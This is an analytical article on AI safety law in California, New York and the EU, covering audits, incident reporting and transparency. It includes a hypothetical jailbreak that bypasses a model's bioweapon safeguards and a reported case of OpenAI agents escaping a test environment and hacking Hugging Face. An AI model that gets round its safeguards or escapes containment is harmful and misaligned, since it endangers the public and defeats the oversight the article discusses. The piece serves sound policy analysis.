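California lawmakers have tried several times to require outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required them annually. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. On outside evaluation, the final law only requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

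In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that provide for AI auditors but don't require developers to use them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a LessWrong post, summarises both. SB 813 lets the state accredit "independent verification organisations" to audit AI systems, and the criteria for choosing them are due by 1 May 2027. If somebody later sues a developer over harm, a court can consider such an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence.

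The incentive in SB 813 may attract companies that worry about lawsuits. But it could mainly attract companies that expect to pass an audit, and those that most need one would be free to avoid it.

On 18 November the state published recommendations that go much further. They would have California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Making these proposals binding will take new legislation. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. The US Justice Department also has a task force that targets the state's AI laws.

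### A fault found three months after release

To see how the laws and agreements would work together, suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 February 2027, when all three laws apply. The company sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code, the Accord and the Paris Call. On 1 May, a university team tells the company about a short prompt that gets round the model's safeguards against biological weapons almost every time. The team used the public version of the model, and nobody has been harmed.

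Under SB 53 the company would probably have nothing to report. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A broken safeguard is none of these. The company could leave its February transparency report unchanged even if the report described the safeguard as effective, but repeating that description after 1 May might count as a misleading statement.

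If the company repaired the model by retraining it, it might have to publish a new report, because SB 53 requires one for a substantially modified version. Blocking the prompt with a separate filter probably wouldn't count as modifying the model. The company could therefore have to publish more after a thorough repair than after a quick one or none at all.

The developer would still have to follow its own safety framework. If the framework promised a new risk assessment whenever a safeguard failed, ignoring the university team could break California's law. New York's law would probably lead to the same result, because its final version shares some of California's key definitions.

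The European rules would oblige the company to do more. Its monitoring should pick up the finding, and it would have to consider whether the finding undermined its stated reasons for considering the model safe enough. If the model report relied on a safeguard that almost always fails, the finding surely would undermine them. The company would then have to revise the report within a reasonable time and send it to the AI Office. The public might see a revised summary, presumably without the prompt.

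The six-monthly update would be less useful here than it sounds, because the Code exempts models whose abilities and uses have not changed.

The Code also protects outside evaluators if a company has given them access. If they disclose responsibly, the company must not retaliate and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A university team with an ordinary account might not qualify for these protections.

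Under the White House Accord, the company's internal team should make sure the fault gets fixed, the auditor could check the repair, and the board committee would hear about it. The company would not have to tell the public anything. The Paris Call commits the company to disclosing known risks, including this one on a strict reading, but it sets no deadline and nobody can enforce it.

So the public would most likely hear about the fault from the university team. It would be harder to find out whether the company had repaired it, because none of the three laws requires a published reply and companies seldom document one voluntarily.

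If somebody then uses the prompt and one person dies, the company would have to tell the AI Office in the EU within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. In California it might still have nothing to report, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and a person misusing a model does not count as the developer losing control of it. Any report in either place would go to the authorities, and Californians would learn of it at most through an annual summary with the names removed.

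### Compliance so far

There is little public evidence yet of how well companies comply. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must begin issuing its annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Commission could not enforce the European rules before August 2026, and New York's are not in force.

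The best-known test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed the broader 2024 bill. OpenAI did disclose the incident, but by the officials' reading, SB 53 did not require it to, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to give the government early warning.

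In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous. Because SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises they publish, it also gives them a reason to make those promises vaguer.

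Critics also complain that the documents are thin. Moses writes that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. A short personal post can't establish such a broad claim, though METR found one clear example when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments but sets no standard for the summary's length or precision. OpenAI's single paragraph on METR's tests of GPT-5.6 would probably be enough under the law to show the extent of METR's involvement, even without any of the three time horizons.

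*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

### The case for confidentiality and flexibility

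Companies have argued for keeping some of this information private, and legislators have partly agreed. A late amendment to SB 53 made assessments of models used only inside a company confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Developers now send summaries to the state in confidence. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

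Some of the secrecy is justified. It keeps details from attackers, and it may lead a company to report an incident more frankly, because its competitors and opponents in court can't read the report. But under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

These arguments against disclosure are much stronger for technical details than for basic facts. Telling users that an outside team broke a safeguard in May and that the company repaired it in June would help an attacker very little. Disclosure about internal use is harder to judge, because a full assessment might reveal research methods.

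AEI's report argues that regulation should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* similarly argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this view, letting companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

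That plan depends on the evidence being good enough to learn from. If a law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, the reports will be hard to compare, and if it counts only catastrophes as incidents, there will be few examples to study. California could fix both problems by asking for a few standard details about each test and counting serious near misses as incidents, without dictating how anyone builds a model.
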